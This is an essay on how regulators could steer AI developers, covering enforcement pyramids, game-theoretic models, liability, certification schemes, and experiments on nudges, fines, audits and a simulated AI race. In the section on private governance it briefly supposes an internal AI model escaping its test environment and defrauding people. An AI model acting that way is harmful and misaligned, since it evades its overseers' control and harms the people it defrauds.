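The case for starting with persuasion comes partly from Braithwaite's fieldwork in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes, where managers sometimes cared mainly about money and sometimes about doing the right thing. Nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements even where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. An inspector who treats well-meaning managers as likely criminals insults them and loses their goodwill. Other managers comply only when it is profitable, and will exploit a regulator that never punishes. The inspector can't reliably tell in advance which kind a manager is, and the same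 manager may behave both ways at different times.

Persuasion also uses fewer of a regulator's resources than prosecution. A mining inspectorate that prefers to prosecute will spend more time in court than in mines. When technology changes quickly, detailed rules go out of date, so the regulator has to rely on companies to follow the purpose of a rule as well as its wording. Friendly inspectors also learn more. Safety directors at coal mines would take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and ask the inspector to insist on it. Safety staff at an AI developer might do the same, but only if the regulator had the power to make the company comply.

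Ayres and Braithwaite thought that persuasion depends on regulators having penalties to use if it fails. They cited Chester Bowles, who worked on price controls in the United States during the Second World War. He thought that 20% of companies would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey if the threat to punish the 5% was credible. These figures are an administrator's impression, but they illustrate how punishing a few companies could influence many more.

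A credible threat also requires penalties of different sizes. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, so stations can safely ignore most of its warnings. An AI regulator that could only ban a model would face the same problem once millions of people depended on that model. Intermediate penalties can also discourage stalling if they grow while a company negotiates. Otherwise, a company that can negotiate indefinitely gains by putting off the cost of compliance.

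A study of 96 Australian agencies provides suggestive evidence. One group had enormous powers and almost never used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, for example, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig. Ayres and Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns" and suggested that the severity of the top penalty lets a regulator stay at the bottom of the pyramid. Braithwaite had argued in an earlier paper on the theory, *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, that removing the harshest penalties would leave less room for self-regulation. But he presented the idea as tentative, because the study could not show whether the powerful agencies achieved their goals any better than the others.

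### The enforcement game

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, arrived at similar advice while assuming that companies care only about their own costs. In his example, a company can either comply with the purpose of a pollution rule or evade it, and an agency can enforce the rule flexibly or to the letter. Each cell gives the company's yearly cost and the pollution removed:

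| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| Company evades | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

Scholz based two of the cells on cases in California. In one district, a company changed its production process with the agency's unofficial consent, which cut emissions more than the legally required equipment would have and cost less. In another, a company fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest device the law allowed and ran it at minimal efficiency. The figures are rough estimates, and the other two cells are hypothetical.

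The company and the agency face a prisoner's dilemma. The company saves $1 million by evading, and the agency removes another 25 tons by enforcing to the letter, regardless of what the other does. If they meet only once, they therefore end up in the bottom right cell, although both would prefer the top left one.

Repeated meetings can solve this problem if the agency plays tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying whatever the company did in the previous round. A company that always evades saves $1 million in the first year and then pays $1 million more than it needed to in every later year. If it values each year at a fraction *δ* of the year before, the later losses amount to *δ*/(1 − *δ*) million dollars today. Evasion therefore doesn't pay if *δ* is at least one half. The cutoff is the same if the company evades for one year and then cooperates again, because it saves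 $1 million and then pays $2 million extra while the agency retaliates. The cutoff is also one half for the agency, which is tempted to abandon flexibility.

More generally, if evasion gains *g* once and punishment costs *l* in each later round, permanent evasion doesn't pay when

*δ* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *l*).

The value of *δ* depends on how patient the company is and how likely it thinks another round is. Suppose an AI developer discounts next year by 10% but sees an even chance that the race will be over by then. Its *δ* is then 0.45, so with Scholz's payoffs it would evade. Askell and colleagues' worry that rapid progress could turn the contest into a single round therefore applies to regulation as well as to agreements between companies.

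Slow detection has a similar effect. If the agency takes two years to notice evasion, the company saves $1 million each year before the retaliation starts, and the cutoff rises from 50% to about 71%. Outside audits can therefore support cooperation by speeding up detection, without changing the penalties, if the regulator sees the results.

The advice to be cooperative, tough and forgiving follows from two very different views of companies. Scholz recommends forgiveness because it makes a return to compliance profitable, and Braithwaite because it encourages managers to think of themselves as law-abiding. A regulator can therefore use the same strategy without knowing which view fits a particular company.

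### Self-regulation to forestall law

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a second pyramid for whole industries. Its levels, from bottom to top, are self-regulation, rules that companies write and the state enforces, ordinary regulation with penalties at the regulator's discretion, and regulation with automatic penalties. A business journal used the phrase "Self-regulate or else" to sum up the message of the chairman of Australia's Trade Practices Commission, where Braithwaite was then a part-time commissioner.

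Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how the threat of a law can lead companies to regulate themselves. Consumers who want a law have to organise and lobby for it, which is expensive. Companies can voluntarily do part of what the law would require, so that campaigning for the rest is no longer worth the expense.

For example, suppose a law would be worth 25 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 10. If companies voluntarily provide safety worth 15, the law would add only 10, so the public would gain nothing by campaigning. The public is as well off as if it had campaigned for the law, and the companies avoid the rest of the law's burden. An earlier version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out the conditions under which self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy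 are included.

In the same example, companies need to provide less as the threat fades. They need to provide only 5 if the campaign would cost 20, and nothing if it would cost more than 25. On this theory, AI developers' promises should be most generous when legislators seem ready to act, and weaken after a bill fails or a government announces that it will not regulate. Companies may also break promises they made under an earlier threat.

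The economists tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. As membership increased, companies reduced their releases, as the theory predicts. However, places with more conservationists may also have more customers and employees who dislike pollution, and companies could be responding to them. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon also mentions a less political reason for voluntary environmental work, that reducing pollution may reduce costs.

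There is better evidence that voluntary programmes weaken demand for law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. This makes an industry-wide pledge by AI developers hard to judge. Joint membership reassures each company that its rivals face the same restraint, which is an advantage in the formal models, but it also reduces the pressure for a law that could enforce the pledge. If the companies later abandon the pledge, campaigners have to rebuild that pressure, and they may not have enough time in a fast-moving race.

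### When the regulator cannot escalate

Fines for water pollution in Britain were tiny when Keith Hawkins studied the inspectors there in the early 1980s, so the inspectors talked about the humiliation of appearing in court and made prosecution sound like the inevitable result of resistance. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that the penalties companies expect may matter more than the ones they would really face. But they doubted that a regulator could keep bluffing for long in a more litigious country such as the United States. The largest AI developers can afford to challenge almost any penalty, and if a regulator lost in public, companies would be less likely to believe its later warnings.

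Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, acknowledged that severe penalties are expensive and demand a capable state. He suggested that a weak regulator could bring in more outside partners as it escalates. He also proposed letting whistleblowers, who are usually senior people who know what is going on inside the company, prosecute their employers and keep 25% of the penalty. Whistleblowers could help with AI because much of the evidence concerns models that outsiders never see. However, the reward depends on a legal penalty, so it would not apply to a company that had broken only its own promise.

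The repeated meetings that build trust between an agency and a few companies also make it easier for the companies to win the agency over, which is why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to take part.

The legal scholar Christine Parker described a political obstacle, the "compliance trap", in a 2006 article about the enforcement of Australian competition law. In responsive regulation, a penalty is meant to show that the company did something wrong, as well as costing it money. If politicians and the public don't take the offence seriously, executives will see a tough penalty as unfair and lobby against the agency, which may then lose support. If the agency is lenient to avoid a conflict, executives have little reason to take the law seriously. A regulator can't escape this trap by choosing penalties more cleverly, because it needs political support for the law itself. The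 trap is likely to arise when an AI developer skips a required test without hurting anyone, since its lawyers can present the offence as a paperwork error.

### Large prizes and irreversible harm

Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that some offences are so lucrative that no penalty will deter them. If skipping a safety test gains a developer $20 million and the punishment costs it $1 million a year, then by the formula above it will comply only if it values a dollar next year at 95 cents or more today. For a company that expects the first successful developer to take most of the market, the gain could be far larger than any fine.

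They replied that the regulator should then suspend or revoke the company's licence so that it can no longer offend, instead of trying to deter it. For an AI developer, this could mean blocking a release or stopping a training run. The speed penalty in Han and colleagues' model is closer to this than to a fine. But a regulator can only suspend a licence if the law already requires one, and AI developers have an interest in opposing such a law.

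Tit for tat also allows a company one successful offence before the regulator responds. That is tolerable when the offence is a year of extra pollution, but after a catastrophe there may be no second round. Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that persuasion fails against a purely profit-seeking company that the regulator will meet only once. Even then, they would not have the regulator always punish automatically, because the state has the resources to do that only for the most serious offences.

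One solution is to punish earlier and smaller breaches. A regulator can warn a developer over a late safety report, fine it for missing a test, and block its next release if it continues, before anyone gets hurt. This replaces one dangerous decision with a series of less dangerous ones. The approach works to the extent that the companies that neglect small duties are the ones that take large risks. But a company might file every report on time and still release a dangerous model.

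The regulator can also start with tougher measures. Braithwaite's web page *Responsive regulation* describes starting with milder ones as a presumption, which leaves room for exceptions. Drug regulators, which Ayres and Braithwaite counted among the "benign big guns", can refuse to let a company sell a product that was very expensive to develop. They can do this before any disaster happens and still cooperate with companies day to day. A similar rule for AI would need to cover internal use if an unreleased model could already do serious damage.

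Speed is a problem for both approaches. Each step up the pyramid takes time, especially if the developer appeals, and the developer may release several more models before the regulator reaches the next step.

### Paying for harm with limited liability

The law could make developers pay for whatever harm they cause, instead of relying on a regulator to choose the right penalty. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models when this would work. In the model, a single developer chooses how novel to make an AI system. Greater novelty makes the system more useful but its side effects harder to predict.

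Let *u* be the revenue from the system, *h* the harm to each person, and *N* the number of people other than the developer. The developer suffers only its own harm, so it will release the system whenever *h* is below *u*. Society gains only if *h* is below *u*/(*N* + 1), because all *N* + 1 people are harmed. If the developer has to compensate everyone else, it pays *Nh* on top of its own loss, so it releases the system only when society gains. Full liability therefore leads it to choose the right amount of novelty and testing without further regulation.

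Companies can't pay unlimited damages. Suppose a system would earn $100 million and has a one-in-ten chance of doing $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so society would be better off without the system. A developer that had to pay in full would expect to lose $100 million and would not release it. If the developer can't pay more than the $100 million it earns, it expects to pay only $10 million and keep $90 million, so it releases the system.

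Guerreiro and colleagues found that mandatory testing can largely fix this. In their model, the developer first tries the system on a small group, which reveals how harmful it is. If the test goes badly, the developer withdraws the system, because damages would take all its revenue and it would still suffer some of the harm itself. When testing is cheap, combining tests with capped liability comes close to the best possible outcome.

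Tests work less well without liability. Even if a regulator controls every release, the developer chooses a more novel and riskier system than society would want, because it bears little of the harm from systems that pass the tests.

The result depends on tests that are harmless and reveal every danger, but some dangers of an AI system may appear only after wide release. The model also has no rival developers, so a developer that waits for test results loses a little revenue but cannot fall behind a competitor. Finally, the model caps damages at the developer's revenue. A developer that could shield some of that revenue would still profit from releasing a system it knew to be harmful.

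### Private regulators and a shield from lawsuits

If government agencies know too little about AI, they could leave the details of regulation to specialists. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would license several private regulators, and each company would have to choose one but could switch later. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and could develop new methods of oversight, including some that use AI.

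*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme based on this idea. A government commission licenses private bodies, which set safety and security standards and audit developers once a year. Developers that choose to join and pass the audit are protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. They lose this protection if they behave recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It doesn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, such as when an internal model escapes its test environment and defrauds people.

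Ball argues that liability for misuse is poorly suited to AI. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and AI has an even wider range of uses. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed to the harm.

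Developers may flock to the most lenient certifier. As a safeguard, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of a certifier that neglects its duties, which would strip protection from every developer it certified. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier that attracts careless ones. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and reserves it for serious misconduct. As with the power to take a television station off the air, a commission may hesitate to use it, because doing so would expose several innocent companies to lawsuits. A certifier can impose a milder penalty by withdrawing protection from a single developer, but it may be reluctant to do so because it competes for developers as customers.

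The exchange also depends on companies fearing lawsuits. A developer that expects to win in court, or that worries more about losing the race, gains little from the shield and may not join. Developers that do join face less of the legal risk that would otherwise make them careful. Guerreiro and colleagues found that testing works best in combination with liability, while Ball's scheme partly replaces liability with testing. That could still be an improvement if the audits are strict and courts would otherwise award damages more or less at random, as he fears. He also suggests a compromise that would end the full shield above some level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that level, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, or the developer could lose its protection altogether.

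### Tax credits and government purchases

Governments could also pay for safety. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that this is more realistic in the United States than new prohibitions, because it imposes no compliance costs and does not slow development. His first proposal is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the 1983 Orphan Drug Act, which rewarded companies for developing treatments for rare diseases. Hundreds of these drugs won approval in the following decades. The credit changed what drug companies spent their money on, even though they already had plenty of it.

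Arbel also proposes a credit for customers who use certified AI services, perhaps 10% of the price. It would apply to foreign developers too, encouraging them to get certified much as American energy-efficiency incentives led foreign manufacturers to redesign their appliances. The government could also give safer developers priority in its purchasing, faster security clearances and access to its data.

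In a race between developers, a research credit makes safety work cheaper but leaves the reward for finishing first unchanged. In Gan's model, developers responded to more productive safety research by going faster, which cancelled part of the benefit. A customer credit or purchasing preference gives a careful developer revenue that a careless rival can't get, so it reduces the loss from being the only careful one. But it would have to be worth more than the business the developer loses by releasing later.

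Companies might also relabel ordinary research as safety research, particularly since more capable models tend to score better on many safety tests. Arbel replies that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would not be worth the trouble or the damage to their reputations. But a company needs no elaborate scheme to claim the credit for work it would have done anyway, and the government would then be paying without changing what the company does.

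Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, is more sceptical of rewards in general and concludes that punishment is more useful in regulation. Companies respond well to rewards in a competitive market because they can't control the market, but when a regulator hands out the rewards, they are more likely to look for ways to exploit the rules. The objection applies most strongly to a tax credit that depends on the company's own description of its research. A government department that buys an AI system and tests it before paying is harder to fool, at least about the qualities it knows how to test.

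## Experiments on nudges, pledges, fines and audits

There are too few AI developers to test a pledge or a fine on a random selection of them. But researchers have tested nudges, promises, fines and audits on taxpayers, parents, factories and paid volunteers, and some of the results would have been hard to predict from theory.

### How large the effects of nudges are

Mertens et al. (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies of nudges covering about 2.1 million people. They reported an average effect (Cohen's *d*) of 0.45, since corrected to 0.43. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the nudged and comparison groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. An effect of that size puts the average nudged person ahead of about two thirds of the comparison group. Nudges that changed the structure of a choice, for example by setting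 a default, worked better than nudges that gave information or helped people carry out their intentions.

Published studies probably exaggerate the effect of nudges. Journals prefer striking results, and a small trial has to find a large effect to reach statistical significance. If small trials with disappointing results go unpublished, the small trials that are published will show larger effects than the big ones. Mertens et al. found this pattern in their data and judged the bias moderate, but Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged it severe. Their correction reduced the average from 0.43 to 0.04, which would put the average nudged person ahead of only 52% of the comparison group. The estimate fell from 0.25 to zero for nudges that give information, and from 0.58 to 0.12 for nudges that change the structure of a choice,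 though the margin of error for the second group ran from zero to 0.43.

The title of *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier and colleagues, 2022) overstates its findings. The corrected data were about equally consistent with an average effect and with none, and nudges clearly differed in their effects. In a later *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues wrote that they would now say "no overall evidence". They estimated that about a fifth of the nudges in academic studies have an effect size above 0.3. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion by another method in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, but made an exception for defaults.

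In September 2026, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objected that both corrections assume the true effects of nudges are spread symmetrically around their average. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that almost half of all nudges backfire. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a great many negative results would have to be missing. But the same data would appear if few nudges backfire, most do almost nothing and a few work well. Using only the positive results, Replication Index estimated their average at 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. The objection is sound, but that figure is of limited use to an official choosing a new nudge, who can't know beforehand whether it will work.

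Government trials avoid much of this argument. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained all 126 trials that two of the largest American nudge units had run, covering 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from roughly 17.5% to 18.9%. The average gain in trials published in academic journals was 8.7 points, and DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, showed that leaving out a single study about bananas lowers the journal average to 6.4 points. They argued more broadly that an average over such different nudges describes none of them.

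Other kinds of behavioural measures do not look much stronger. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 earlier meta-analyses, which covered incentives and training in decision-making as well as nudges. The average effect was 0.173 before correction for publication bias and 0.063 after.

A gain of 1.4 points is worthwhile when a letter costs almost nothing and goes to a million people. Some nudges also do far better than the average. Frey and Ethayarajh cite an American study in which automatic enrolment raised the share of new employees in a retirement plan from 49% to 86%, while letters comparing households' electricity use with their neighbours' cut consumption by only about 2%. The pension default worked because many employees would otherwise have done nothing, whereas an AI developer has to act to release a model. A default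 could still matter inside the company if, for instance, software blocked every release until someone had signed off the safety tests, but managers would have to install that default and could remove it.

### Letters to companies

Most nudge trials concern individuals. The best trials on companies come from tax authorities, which can compare thousands of firms and have records of what each one paid.

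Boning, Guyton and colleagues (2018), in *Heard it Through the Grapevine*, studied 12,172 American firms that seemed to be falling behind on the taxes they withhold from wages. The Internal Revenue Service left one group alone, sent another a letter and sent an officer to visit the third. The letter, which mentioned the drop in the firm's deposits and possible penalties, raised payments by 34% for one quarter, after which the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from chance. The visit raised payments by 276% in the first quarter, and they were still 98% higher a year after the visit. These percentages come from a logarithmic measure that gives heavy weight to firms that went from paying nothing to paying something. In the quarter after the treatment, 58% of the firms left alone paid any tax, and a visit raised that share by about 13 percentage points.

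The visits also affected firms that no officer had been to. Other clients of the same tax preparer paid 2% more, presumably because they heard about the visits. But subsidiaries of the visited firms paid 9.3% less, perhaps because the parent company had moved money to the firm the officer was checking. An AI developer might similarly put its best safety staff on the model that outsiders were examining, leaving fewer of them to work on its other models.

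A trial of nudges in the Dominican Republic had more encouraging results. For *The $100 Million Nudge*, Holz, List and colleagues (2020) worked with the country's tax authority to message more than 56,000 firms before the filing deadline. Compared with firms that got a plain reminder, firms paid 18% more if the message added that any punishment for evasion would be public, and 44% more if it added that evaders could go to prison. When the prison message also said that the authority might treat mistakes as deliberate, payments roughly doubled. The increases came mostly from firms no longer claiming that their income was exempt.

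The largest firms responded most. Such evidence is unusual because researchers seldom get to experiment on the biggest companies in a market. In the 2022 version of the paper, Holz and List estimate the total gain at $184 million, down from $193 million in the first estimate, and note that the largest firms pay 84% of the country's corporate income tax.

The threat behind the messages was real. A new law had made tax evasion punishable by prison, newspapers were reporting on jailed business owners and accountants, and the authority had raised the share of taxpayers it audited from 8% to 12%. The nudge changed how much firms thought about an existing penalty. An AI developer that breaks its own pledge faces no comparable penalty for a letter to remind it of. The publicity message is the closer parallel, because published rankings of AI developers also rely on fear of exposure, but that message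 was about publicizing legal punishments.

Other trials on companies fit this reading. Brockmeyer, Smith and colleagues found that tax messages worked better when they mentioned what other businesses had reported about their dealings with the firm, and that the improvement lasted. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) describes an experiment on about 4,700 German websites that were breaking privacy law because their operators had left one setting of a Google tool switched off. Of the operators who received a notice, 57% fixed the problem, compared with 9% of those who received none. After a letter from legal researchers that called the fault a breach of the law, 76% acted, compared with 34% after an email from computer scientists about privacy. The fix took minutes and did not require operators to give up anything they valued, unlike a safety test that delays a release.

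### Impact statements at an AI conference

The closest thing to a large trial of a nudge on AI researchers is a rule that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, introduced in 2020. It required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible good and bad consequences for society. The rule was firmer than most nudges because authors had to write something, but they could write that the question did not apply, and they did not have to change their research.

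Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all the accepted papers and found that authors varied widely in how much they engaged with the task and how willing they were to discuss harms as well as benefits. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample closely and found that authors also varied in how specifically they described consequences. In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with questions about social impact in a checklist. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the statements changed what researchers studied next.

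The prompt was unlikely to have a large effect because researchers write up a paper when the work is finished, too late to change much about the project. Stanford University tried an earlier and firmer prompt, which Bernstein and colleagues described in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). Applicants for certain AI research grants received the money only after discussing the risks of their project with a panel. In the first year, which covered 41 proposals, 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said that the process had influenced the design of their project. That figure may be too high, because people tend to speak well of a committee that has just released their funding. Still, the review took place while researchers could change their plans, and their funding depended on it. A government that wanted to influence a developer's next model would have to intervene at a similarly early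 stage, before the company had spent its money on training.

### When a fine weakens a sense of duty

Legal penalties made the tax letters effective, but a penalty can also do harm. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child collected late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for arriving at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

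After six centres introduced a fine for parents who arrived late, late arrivals there rose over the following weeks to about twice their earlier level. There was no such increase at the other centres, which had no fine. The six centres abolished the fine after twelve weeks, but parents kept arriving late at the higher rate.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. The first is that parents may have hurried before the fine because they felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting. The fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy, and they still saw it that way after the fine was removed. Economists call this the crowding out of motivation. The second is that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. The 10-shekel fine showed them that the worst consequence was minor. A token fine for an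 AI developer's missing safety report could likewise turn an embarrassing breach into a fee for the legal department to pay, or show a company that had feared something worse how little the government minded.

The size of the payment seems to matter. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the same two economists gave students a 50-question intelligence test. Students averaged about 28 correct answers when they received only a fixed fee, about 23 when they also got a tenth of a shekel per correct answer, and more than 34 when they got one or three shekels per correct answer instead. Fines may follow the same pattern as these rewards, since a small fine can also displace another motive without supplying a strong one.

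Some evidence also comes from organisations. Norwegian hospitals could fine local authorities that were slow to find nursing-home places for patients ready to leave. *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?* (Holmås and colleagues, 2010) found that patients stayed longer where hospitals used the fines. The fines were not assigned at random, so the hospitals that used them may have had worse delays for other reasons. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives often weakened people's willingness to act for others, and occasionally strengthened it.

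Tyran and Feld (2006) tested fines in small groups whose members could contribute money to a common fund. Fines too small to make contributing profitable had little effect when the experimenters imposed them, but considerably more when the group had voted for them, probably because members took the vote as a sign that the others meant to contribute. This gives some support to letting companies help write the rules that bind them, though the participants were students with equal stakes and no legal advisers.

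None of this shows that large fines are counterproductive. The prison warnings in the Dominican Republic produced the biggest response of any message, and firms that evade taxes may have had little sense of duty to lose. Crowding out is a danger mainly where people already behave well voluntarily and the fine is too small to replace that motive. The risk for an AI developer therefore depends on whether its safety work is driven by the convictions of its staff or by calculations about cost, and no experiment has measured that.

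### Promises with and without sanctions

Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested this in laboratory experiments for *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992).

Eight participants shared a resource, comparable to a fishing ground. In each round, every participant divided some tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 per token, and the shared resource, which paid well at first and worse as the group put more into it. If the group invested *X* tokens in the resource, it earned a total of 23*X* − *X*²/4 from it. The group's gain over the safe investment was therefore

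18*X* − *X*²/4,

which is highest at 36 tokens, where it comes to 324. But a participant who adds a token bears only part of the resulting fall in everyone's returns. If all eight look after themselves, each invests 8 tokens, the total is 64, and the gain shrinks to 128, about 40% of the maximum.

Ostrom and her co-authors then varied whether the participants could talk, and whether they could pay a fee to fine somebody else. Nothing that participants promised each other was binding. These are the results when everyone had 25 tokens to invest:

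| Arrangement | Share of the maximum gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion and no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines without discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| One discussion, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Discussion, with fines the group chose to adopt | 93% | 90% |

Agreements worked without enforcement in these experiments, contrary to Hobbes's view. A single conversation more than doubled the group's gain, although any participant could have broken the agreement without punishment. Fines without an agreement left groups worse off, because participants spent so much on punishing one another that little of the gain was left. The best results came from groups that agreed on a plan and also chose to allow fines. Their members broke the agreement in only 4% of decisions, compared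 with 42% in groups that had the same choice and declined fines. Because the groups made this choice themselves, part of the difference may be that more cooperative people were readier to accept fines.

Promises also held better when participants had less power to do damage. Groups that could talk repeatedly obtained nearly all of the possible gain when each participant had 10 tokens. When each had 25, one cheat could do much more harm before the others reacted, and agreements were less stable. Agreements between AI developers may likewise become more fragile as each company acquires more computing power.

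The experiment is encouraging for voluntary commitments in some respects. It had about the right number of participants for a comparison with AI developers, and they met repeatedly and had strong reasons to cheat. But after every round they could see how much the group had invested, and when they could fine one another, they could also see what each member had done. AI developers can't observe their competitors' internal work that way. The resource also recovered fully between rounds, and there was no prize for using it fastest.

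### Auditors whom the polluters did not choose

Outsiders can supply the missing information if they report honestly. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what makes auditors honest.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential for pollution had to commission an environmental audit every year and send the results to the state pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported violations could therefore expect to lose the client, and making up an acceptable figure took less work than measuring the pollution.

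The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned the auditors at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers returned to a sample of the plants soon after the audits and repeated the measurements, without warning the auditors which ones they would check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures had been accurate.

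The researchers also measured emissions at plants under both systems to check the auditors' reports. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the true share was 59%. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully for the plants that had not chosen them, so the change came from the incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

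In response, the plants cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. These plants were most at risk of penalties, since the regulator seldom punished small violations but could close a plant or cut off its electricity and water for a large one.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) reports a second experiment with the same regulator, which doubled its inspections of a random set of plants. Compliance hardly improved. The regulator's inspectors already had a good idea of where to find the worst offenders, so the extra random inspections mostly found moderate violations of a kind it did not punish. More information changed behaviour only where a penalty was likely.

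This trial has a closer parallel with AI than any of the others. The companies that signed the September 2026 accord agreed to outside audits, and if a developer picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor has the same conflict of interest that corrupted the old system in Gujarat. Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors at random. But the trial can't show that random assignment would be enough, because the researchers introduced it together with central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses, without testing each one separately. The repeat measurements would also be harder to copy. Competent engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, which can be checked against a legal limit, but competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. This makes it harder to catch an auditor who goes easy on a developer.

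### People playing an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a model much like the one behind Han's earlier work on safety pledges into a game for people. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each running a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe work, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe work, which moved them 1.5 steps. An unsafe round also earned 1.4 points more than a safe one, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split them if they were level.

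A participant who won or tied risked losing the prize and all other earnings. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the participant had worked unsafely, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser did not face this risk.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would work more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who disliked risk in a separate test would work more safely than others. Neither prediction came true. Participants worked unsafely just as often at 90% as at 60%.

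The payoffs may explain part of this. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always works safely. A participant who also always works safely shares the prize and ends up with 59 points. A participant who is unsafe in just one round wins the whole prize, and even in the 90% group the risk of losing it is only a ninth of 90%, or 10%, so the expected result is about 99 points. The maximum risk applies only to participants who are unsafe in every round, so it does little to discourage the first unsafe round. A penalty that grows in proportion to the number of breaches has the same weakness when the first breach can win the race.

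Among the other patterns in the choices of 338 participants, the clearest was that people copied their rivals. After a round in which both had worked safely and were level, if the rival switched to unsafe work, the participant's odds of working unsafely in the next round were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high as when the rival kept working safely. Participants who began with an unsafe round also tended to be less safe later.

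The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both participants had worked safely, the one who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one of the two main versions of the analysis and not significant in the other. After a round in which a participant had been the only unsafe one, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. All these findings come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing their predictions fail, and which they describe as exploratory. They also warn that the associations may not be causal, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

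People's readiness to copy each other is consistent with Ostrom's groups and with the tit-for-tat strategies in the theoretical models. It suggests that both visible restraint and visible lapses could spread. The game provides no direct evidence about pledges, because participants could not talk to each other or make commitments. They also risked only their own earnings, so the game left out harm to everyone else. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring, liability and a coordinated slowdown to future versions.

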